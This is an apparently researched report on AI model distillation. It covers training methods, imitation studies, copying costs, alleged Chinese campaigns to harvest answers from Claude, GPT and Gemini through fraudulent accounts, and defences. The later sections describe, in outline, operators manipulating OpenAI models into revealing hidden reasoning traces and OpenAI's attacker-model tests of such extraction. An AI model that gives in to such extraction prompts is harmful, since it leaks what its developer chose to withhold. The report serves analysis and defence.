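A student that trains only on the teacher's text only practises continuing what the teacher wrote. When it works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has not learned how to recover from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student attempt the task first and the teacher respond to the attempt. The standard version needs the teacher's probabilities, but researchers have found ways to do it using only the teacher's text.

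*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge the attempts of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 21 to 41 percentage points on four of seven tests, in one case from 24.2% to 65.0%, and by less than two points on the other three. An alternative method, which trains a separate network to tell Qwen3-4B's answers from GPT-5.2's, raised the 24.2% score by only about three points.

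A teacher can also explain what went wrong. In *EvoOPD* (2026), it reads the student's answers and sends back a diagnosis and corrections. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets the student consult a stronger model during long tasks, then trains the student on the successful attempts so that it can manage without the stronger model.

A rival could also use another model's grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million attempts (512 in each of 10,400 training steps) to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, and kept the cost down by checking the answers with simple rules. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders on this scale, because it would cost too much and such grades are too unreliable to help greatly.

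### Copied style and copied skill

The first attempts to copy ChatGPT from its answers worked less well than they seemed to. By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on those answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text. Most of the text came from conversations that users had posted online, so the team did not need to buy it from OpenAI.

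In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned how ChatGPT writes. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, one model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. That model's answers sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's but were often wrong.

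Copying a narrow skill worked better. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after training on the general conversations. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation posed little threat to a company with a real lead in its underlying model. But they started with models that were very weak by later standards, and their examples contained no long reasoning traces.

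Two 2025 experiments used both traces and better starting models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 examples from R1. For comparison, it also trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a closely related version of Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tests were AIME, a broader set of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and very hard science questions (GPQA Diamond).

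| Model | Teacher's examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no reasoning training | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 (teacher) | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher of s1) | – | 60.0% | – | – |

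Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 chips. To get the 1,000 training examples, the team first generated traces for about 59,000 questions, then picked ones that were hard, varied and well formatted. Training on all 59,000 brought little further gain, and training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results. The team judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct, so the student seems to have learned mostly from how the solutions were worked out.

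AIME has only 30 problems, so s1 went from 8 correct to 15. It reached 17, one short of its teacher, when the team added "Wait" to its reasoning to stop it from finishing early. Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that this mostly imitates the appearance of a reasoning model. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning exceed their earlier best when they think for longer. Most of s1's apparent benefit from longer thinking comes from comparing it with runs that the researchers had cut short.

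The copies of R1 are better evidence that ability can transfer. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning alone on every test. It closed about 86% of the gap between the untrained version and R1 on AIME, and 58% on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Smaller distilled models scored lower on AIME, with 55.5% at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. DeepSeek was also copying its own model, with full traces and as many examples as it wanted, which a rival using someone else's API would rarely have.

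### Skills and facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, examined the difference between skill and knowledge. They invented facts that a student could not work out for itself, using tables that assign a random digit to each pair of digits. The skill was combining several table lookups in a branching order, when the student had practised only simple chains. One teacher knew extra tables, and another had the extra skill.

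The researchers distilled both teachers into four small models. Students of the skilled teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had not seen before, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the knowledgeable teacher correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables.

Most of this difference came from the training objective. There are two common ways to measure how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's *p*:

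$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The main experiment used the reverse measure, which weights each error by the student's own probability. A student that has never been trained on a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, so the reverse measure barely penalises it for missing that answer. The forward measure weights errors by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the omission heavily. When the researchers switched to the forward measure, recall rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

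Plain training on a teacher's text works like the forward measure, because the teacher's choices decide what the student has to learn. A rival can therefore copy facts through an API, but it has to ask for them, because a student can't guess a missing table entry from the others. This fits the 2023 result, in which the copies gained ChatGPT's factual knowledge only from its answers to the right kind of questions. To copy a skill, the rival needs enough examples to show the pattern, which the student can then apply to new cases.

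The effect was much smaller on real tasks. Tang and Yang distilled a teacher model that scored 43.8% on recent maths competition problems into a student that scored 17.4%. Distillation raised the student's score to 23.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap. On questions about events of 2026, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after distillation from a teacher that answered 84.6% correctly. Both distillations used the reverse measure.

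A rival can copy some skills without changing the student's weights. In *D-Skill* (2026), a capable model compares the teacher's and the student's attempts at the same tasks, then writes instructions for the student. These instructions closed 75–95% of the gap between student and teacher on spreadsheet work, a simulated household and chess puzzles. They helped the student plan, check its work and use tools, but could not make it calculate more deeply or perceive better.

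### What the answers cost

Suppose a rival buys 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, which is between Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the answers would cost $500,000. The rival would also pay a smaller amount for the text of its questions.

The cost of copying a model this way depends mostly on how long its answers are. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. At the high end, Interconnects guesses that the exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic has alleged were 10,000–25,000 tokens each.

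| Purchase | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to distil R1 | 4 billion | $100,000 |
| 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens | 20 billion | $500,000 |
| 10 million answers of 10,000–25,000 tokens | 100–250 billion | $2.5–6.25 million |

These are small sums for a company that trains large models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4, which came out in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic had roughly $6.5 billion of compute left after serving customers in the first half of 2026. That is about 13,000 times the $500,000 bill, though that compute was also used for experiments and more than one model.

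Training on the purchased text also takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The student's extra training would therefore take about a thousandth of R1's compute and a ten-thousandth of o1's.

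But the rival needs a good model to start from, and these figures don't include its cost. R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 740 times as many as the rival buys in the example. A rival can avoid this expense by starting from someone else's open-weight model, if one is good enough.

A rival also has to work out what to ask. Lambert says that finding good questions is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset, and that the strongest model is frequently not the best teacher. Some open projects got better results from smaller models. One possible reason is that a strong teacher's reasoning can be too difficult for the student to learn from; *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) cites evidence for this.

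Copying from a model's answers mainly saves the rival human labour and compute. Western labs pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese labs could hire such experts at home but prefer to use models because they are far cheaper and less trouble. Buying answers also lets a rival use someone else's chips without committing to a data centre.

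Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings vary by subject. For the Qwen models distilled from R1, Epoch AI found that the saving in initial training was several-fold on science questions but more than a hundredfold on mathematics. A rival that wants only one narrow ability can therefore save much more compute than one that wants to match the whole model.

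### What the rival must still supply

A distilled student has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement from the teacher's. It may not behave like the teacher on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

The answers also don't include the practice tasks, rewards or failed experiments that went into developing the teacher model. When the lab improves its model, the rival has to buy a new set of answers or work out the same improvement itself.

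Distillation also doesn't provide chips for serving customers. A smaller student needs less computing power per answer, which helps a rival that is short of chips. But Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

Imitation alone also gives the student no dependable way past the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) expresses the limit in terms of the error each model makes when predicting text:

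$$\lim_{N_S,\,D_S \to \infty} L_S = L_T$$

As the student's size and training data grow without limit, its error approaches the teacher's. The same paper finds that, for a student of fixed size, a better teacher helps up to a point, then makes the student worse.

A student can still overtake its teacher if the rival adds something of its own. The rival could train the student only on the teacher's better work, such as solutions that reach the right number or programs that pass their tests. A student can also learn from several teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how frontier labs train separate specialists and then distil them into a single model. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because the company had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus.

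The rival can also continue with reinforcement learning, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that most of the progress comes from this stage. On this view, copied answers give a model a quick start, and cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much. R1-Zero supports this argument because reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked examples. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, so it had some exposure to another lab's answers. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek gave the same kind of training to a 7-billion-parameter maths model that was older than o1. That model reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned in the usual way.

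Distillation matters more for small models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, whereas its distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. A rival with little compute therefore has more to gain from copying than one that can do large training runs of its own. Such a rival will also find it harder to improve on what it copied, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes on generating attempts. Interconnects notes that the student model has to generate these itself, so the rival can't buy them from another lab.

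## How much have rivals gained from models that were announced or sold?

A rival can learn something useful from the announcement of a new model, before buying any of the model's answers. The clearest case is o1, which OpenAI announced in 2024 as a large advance. OpenAI explained in outline where the advance came from, but hid the reasoning traces that a rival would most have wanted to copy.

### From o1 to R1

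OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on September 12, 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of that year's AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier flagship. OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published charts showing that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more time spent reasoning. It also published a few complete reasoning traces as samples. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one factor in that decision.

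Competitors could tell from this how large the gain was, roughly how OpenAI had achieved it, and that more compute would increase it. They still had to work out which practice problems to use and how to reward the model for solving them.

DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. It released R1, with its weights, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement. By then OpenAI had released the full version of o1, and the two models performed almost equally in DeepSeek's tests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1. Alibaba and Google had also shown early reasoning models before the end of 2024.

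This is the "four minute mile" effect from the first section, in which more effort goes into something once people know it is possible. Epoch AI gives AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a second example. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

The running story also shows why such cases are hard to interpret. The Australian John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days after Bannister set it, but Landy had already come within about two seconds of four minutes several times and might have broken the barrier that summer anyway. DeepSeek was in a similar position. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Journalists had also been writing about a secret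 reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, so competitors may have started work before OpenAI announced o1.

The announcement also left plenty of room for wrong guesses. Many outside researchers guessed that o1 either used a second model to grade every step of its reasoning or searched through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek tried both methods while developing R1, and its paper reports that both failed. Even a competitor that knows the general approach still has to pay for experiments. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

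OpenAI's public lead lasted about four months. Its real lead was longer, because it had the method for some time before September 2024. Staying silent would probably have extended that lead, but perhaps by months rather than years, because DeepSeek was already close.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI suspected copying because R1 appeared so soon and DeepSeek reported such low costs. At the end of January 2025, it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported at the same time that Microsoft's security researchers had, the previous autumn, seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Neither company published evidence that outsiders could check.

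In a memo to American lawmakers a year later, on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). As Just Security summarises it, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. The claim about employees is more specific than the 2025 statement, but it still describes what OpenAI saw on its own systems.

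DeepSeek has partly answered the allegations against it. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the company had earlier said that it trained V3, the model it used to build R1, on ordinary web pages and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

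The word "intentionally" allows for the OpenAI answers on those web pages. But the main claim about reasoning is plausible. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces, so DeepSeek could not have bought them in the normal way, and R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek also published its training method, and other groups have since used it to build reasoning models. OpenAI could still be right that DeepSeek's staff collected its models' answers, which they could have used to train other skills, such as writing or following instructions, or to train later models.

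### Anthropic's figures

On the day of OpenAI's memo, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not name a lab. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign.

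| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | What linked it to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers | Request metadata, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
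| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, it is the most direct evidence of what a lab gives up by selling access to a model. Anthropic lost exclusive use of the new model's answers on the day of its release, although a competitor would need longer to turn those answers into a finished product.

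Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, printed an approximation of one prompt, and said that industry partners had seen the same activity in some cases. It published no logs, account records or sample of the exchanges, and only the accused labs could confirm what they did with the answers. The evidence is strongest on who sent the prompts, since metadata that leads to named employees is hard to explain any other way. Anthropic's own systems could not have recorded how much the answers improved the labs' models.

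DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for under 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges are equal in number to about a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. They would cover less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts it graded while training R1-Zero, so Claude can't have been the main grader in that run. But s1 gained a great deal from 1,000 well-chosen traces, so 150,000 could help to start a model off or repair a particular weakness. The count is also a minimum, since it covers only what Anthropic detected, and only on Claude.

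MiniMax's campaign was large enough to matter more. Epoch AI estimates that it could have yielded 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the number needed to distil R1. Epoch agrees with Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

The alleged volumes then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from April 22 to June 5, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts it at over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller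 Claude* (2026). ThePrint attributes more than 151 million of them to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

The 151 million answers would come to about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion at 10,000 each. The higher figure is a tenth of the text that R1's base model was trained on. Anthropic would have earned between $8 million and $38 million from the answers at the previous section's price of $25 per million tokens. That is at most about 0.3% of its revenue for the second quarter alone, so if the allegation is right, the customers who took the most from the model paid almost nothing towards developing the next one.

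The distillation campaigns mostly drew on models less capable than Anthropic's best. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reports that only one distillation case involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model, its most capable families. Anthropic doesn't say there whether this was because those models were newer, more expensive or better guarded.

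### The American government's case

The White House took up the complaint in April 2026, when its science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate copying on an industrial scale. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, doubted that the copied abilities would hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then cabled its diplomats to warn other governments about models distilled from American ones.

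Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The US government soon accused the company of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to build K3 and of using Nvidia chips that American export controls ban, according to *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the fullest official statement on September 8, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies'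 strategy.

That is a much stronger claim than anything Anthropic had published, and the advisory gives readers little to test it with. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills they say each company copied, but no prompts, accounts or volumes. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold such details, but without them readers can judge the advisory only by how well its claims fit public facts.

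Some of the models the agencies list don't fit their accusations. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three of those eight, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out in August or September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the list can't explain the original R1, whose release caused the alarm. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and use under a permissive licence.

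The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. DeepSeek did warn in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. So the figure understated the model's full cost whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

In the advisory, the agencies also allege that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write, analyse and refine the company's own software. This would be the other kind of leak described in the first section, in which a competitor uses a purchased model as a tool for building its next one. A lab would find this kind harder to spot, because a MiniMax engineer fixing a program looks much like any other customer doing so. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects such use to matter more as models begin to speed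 up AI research, and notes that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### The attempt on OpenAI's hidden reasoning

On September 30, OpenAI described a much smaller campaign aimed at something more valuable, the reasoning it has hidden from customers since o1. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that operators had manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases.

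*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first activity to the start of July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. It has since fixed the flaw, which it believes other companies' models share.

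If each of the 16,000 prompts had produced a full trace, the operators would have had sixteen times as many traces as s1 needed, even though 16,000 is far below Anthropic's totals. OpenAI did not say how many of the prompts worked.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this, and the company told him it was sharing nothing further for security reasons. The attribution is therefore weaker than the one Anthropic made in February, when it named the kinds of records it relied on. There is better evidence for the flaw itself, since outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August. The busiest days came after Moonshot had released K3, so the activity on those days can't have contributed to the first version of that model.

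### What the accused companies and China reply

The companies have said little. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment about K3, and neither Moonshot nor MiniMax immediately answered questions about the State Department's cable. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

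Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. After the threats of sanctions over K3, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on copying them, and that some already lead the world in certain skills. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it rejected the September advisory in similar terms, called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese labs. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Its spokesperson did not address the claims about any particular company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded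 accusations and smears*.

The argument from timing works only for the base model, which takes months to train and so can't be built from the answers of an American model released a few weeks earlier. Fine-tuning is much faster. Training s1 took less than half an hour, and MiniMax allegedly began collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release. So even when two models come out close together, the lab behind the second could have had its own base model ready and fine-tuned it on the first model's answers shortly before release.

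The objection that everyone distils is stronger. American labs do train on Chinese models' answers. Nvidia, for example, used answers from DeepSeek-R1 to train its Llama Nemotron models. The day after Anthropic's February accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. SCSP answers that authorisation makes the difference. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows others to distil it, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and its terms forbid customers to build competing models with it. The Ministry of Commerce regards such regional limits as unfair terms imposed by companies that abuse a strong market position.

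This dispute is about whether the copying was wrong, but a lab deciding whether to sell a model is more concerned with whether rivals did copy and whether it helped them. China's position is awkward because the ministry denies that the companies copied American models on an industrial scale while defending distillation as normal and useful. If it is right about distillation, American labs are right to expect it from anyone who can buy access.

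### How far behind are the followers?

If copying works well, the followers should be close behind the leaders. Several organisations have tried to measure the gap in 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute tested how well open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) covers an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers one by Mozilla. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) has the newest estimate, for a model that Moonshot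 released after K3.

| Models | Measured by | Distance behind American or closed models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| Chinese models, June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% lower performance | ChinaTechNews |
| Chinese open-weight models | Mozilla | About 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
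| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days | EconoTimes |

By most of these estimates, the followers were 3 to 8 months behind, and the gap moved towards the lower end of that range during 2026. The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10–15% over the previous year and was still 9% in May.

A rough check is possible with SCSP's figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025. By K3's release, Claude Fable 5 had reached 163, a rise of a little over one point a month. At that rate, K3's score of 158 put it roughly four months behind.

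However, a single number doesn't show how much the gap varies between skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. CAISI warns that its estimate for K3 is less certain than those for other models, because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks. Even K3.1 Pro, which took only 93 days to reach an American model's level on one index, was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

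K3's weakness at hacking would make sense if Moonshot had relied on copied answers. A model trained on another model's answers learns what those answers contain, and Anthropic's safeguards stop its best models from giving much help with cyberattacks. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on that skill, and the other open-weight models in the British tests were not nearly as far behind.

All these estimates compare models that customers can use, so they don't show how far followers are behind the models that American labs keep to themselves. That gap matters most to a lab considering withholding a model. R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, but it was further behind the work of OpenAI's own researchers.

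### Why copying's share is hard to isolate

If rivals lag by a few months, a lab can expect to lead for about that long after a release, but it can't infer how much longer it would lead if nobody could train on its models' answers. SCSP regards the copying as a serious threat, but it warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

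The timing doesn't settle the matter either way. On SCSP's figures, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out and the alleged campaigns had barely begun. It then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies allege that Moonshot was copying from the middle of that year and Alibaba and MiniMax towards the end of it. By July 2026 it was down to 5 points, after a spring in which Anthropic reported much heavier copying. The last change fits the theory that copying closes the gap, but the first two don't. (SCSP read most of these values off a chart by eye, so a point or two either way means little.)

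Compute could explain much of the pattern. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that Chinese labs have stayed a similar distance behind because their share of the world's compute has stayed similar. It expects American data-centre construction to widen the gap in the short run, unless Chinese labs can smuggle or rent enough chips to keep up. The American government accuses Moonshot of both copying Claude and using banned chips to build K3. If both accusations are true, we can't tell from K3's performance whether copying or compute helped more.

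Chinese labs also benefit from skilled researchers and published research. DeepSeek has developed important techniques, including a way to cut the memory a model needs to handle long texts. American labs generally pay better, and Epoch AI finds that they probably have the strongest staff overall, but researchers move in both directions and take what they know with them. Chinese labs publish many of their methods and weights, so one lab's advance soon reaches the others. A lab that never used Claude could also start from an open-weight model that had learned from it, and would then benefit from copying that Anthropic's totals don't include.

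The totals also don't show how labs used what they took. An exchange might have supplied an example for training, a grade, a new practice task or a piece of working software, and these differ greatly in value. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

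The effort the labs allegedly made is some evidence that the answers were useful, since companies don't usually run thousands of accounts, or switch models overnight, for material they can't use. But the answers were also very cheap. Even at $38 million, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have been worth buying if they saved a modest amount of work, so the campaign's size doesn't prove that Qwen depended on them. The best available estimate is still Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute, which comes mainly from experiments in which labs copied their own or openly available models.

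Kratsios' doubts could be tested. If American labs stopped the copying and the followers' lag then grew from four months to a year, copying must have mattered a great deal. If the lag barely changed, the agencies would have been wrong to call copying the core of Chinese labs' strategy. Training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, would be a cleaner test, but only the accused labs could do that. The closest experiment any of them has published is DeepSeek's, which used a model older than o1 and did not measure how much a large collection of Claude's answers would have added.

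## Can a lab sell access and still prevent copying?

American labs began defending against copying before they knew exactly how much it helped their rivals. By the end of 2026 they had several defences in use, and researchers had proposed more. None can make copying impossible, because customers have to see an answer to use it, and a student model can train on whatever they can read. The defences differ in how much they slow copiers and how much they take away from honest customers.

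### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to send customers less information. Many labs used to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which is close to what the original form of distillation needs. Most have since restricted this, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026). OpenAI has shown only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1, and Anthropic has summarised Claude's since Claude 4.

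OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) describes an experiment on how much hiding a model's reasoning traces protects it from copying. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either a strong model's exact reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The models trained on the traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the traces therefore reduces what a copier learns, although the summaries and answers still give it something to learn from.

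Hiding a model's reasoning trace protects nothing if customers can get the model to reveal it, as the operators of the July campaign against OpenAI tried to do. OpenAI has since trained its models to resist such requests. Its API also drops a piece of hidden reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message in the conversation, and separate programs check what the model sends to outside tools. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would produce about 8,600 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Real operators may do better or worse than the six AI models that OpenAI used as attackers.

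Honest customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. O’Shei objects that customers need the traces to supervise agents, since the first sign that an agent has gone wrong is often in its reasoning. A summary may leave that sign out. This problem is worst for companies that let a model work for hours without a person watching, and these are also some of the labs' heaviest users.

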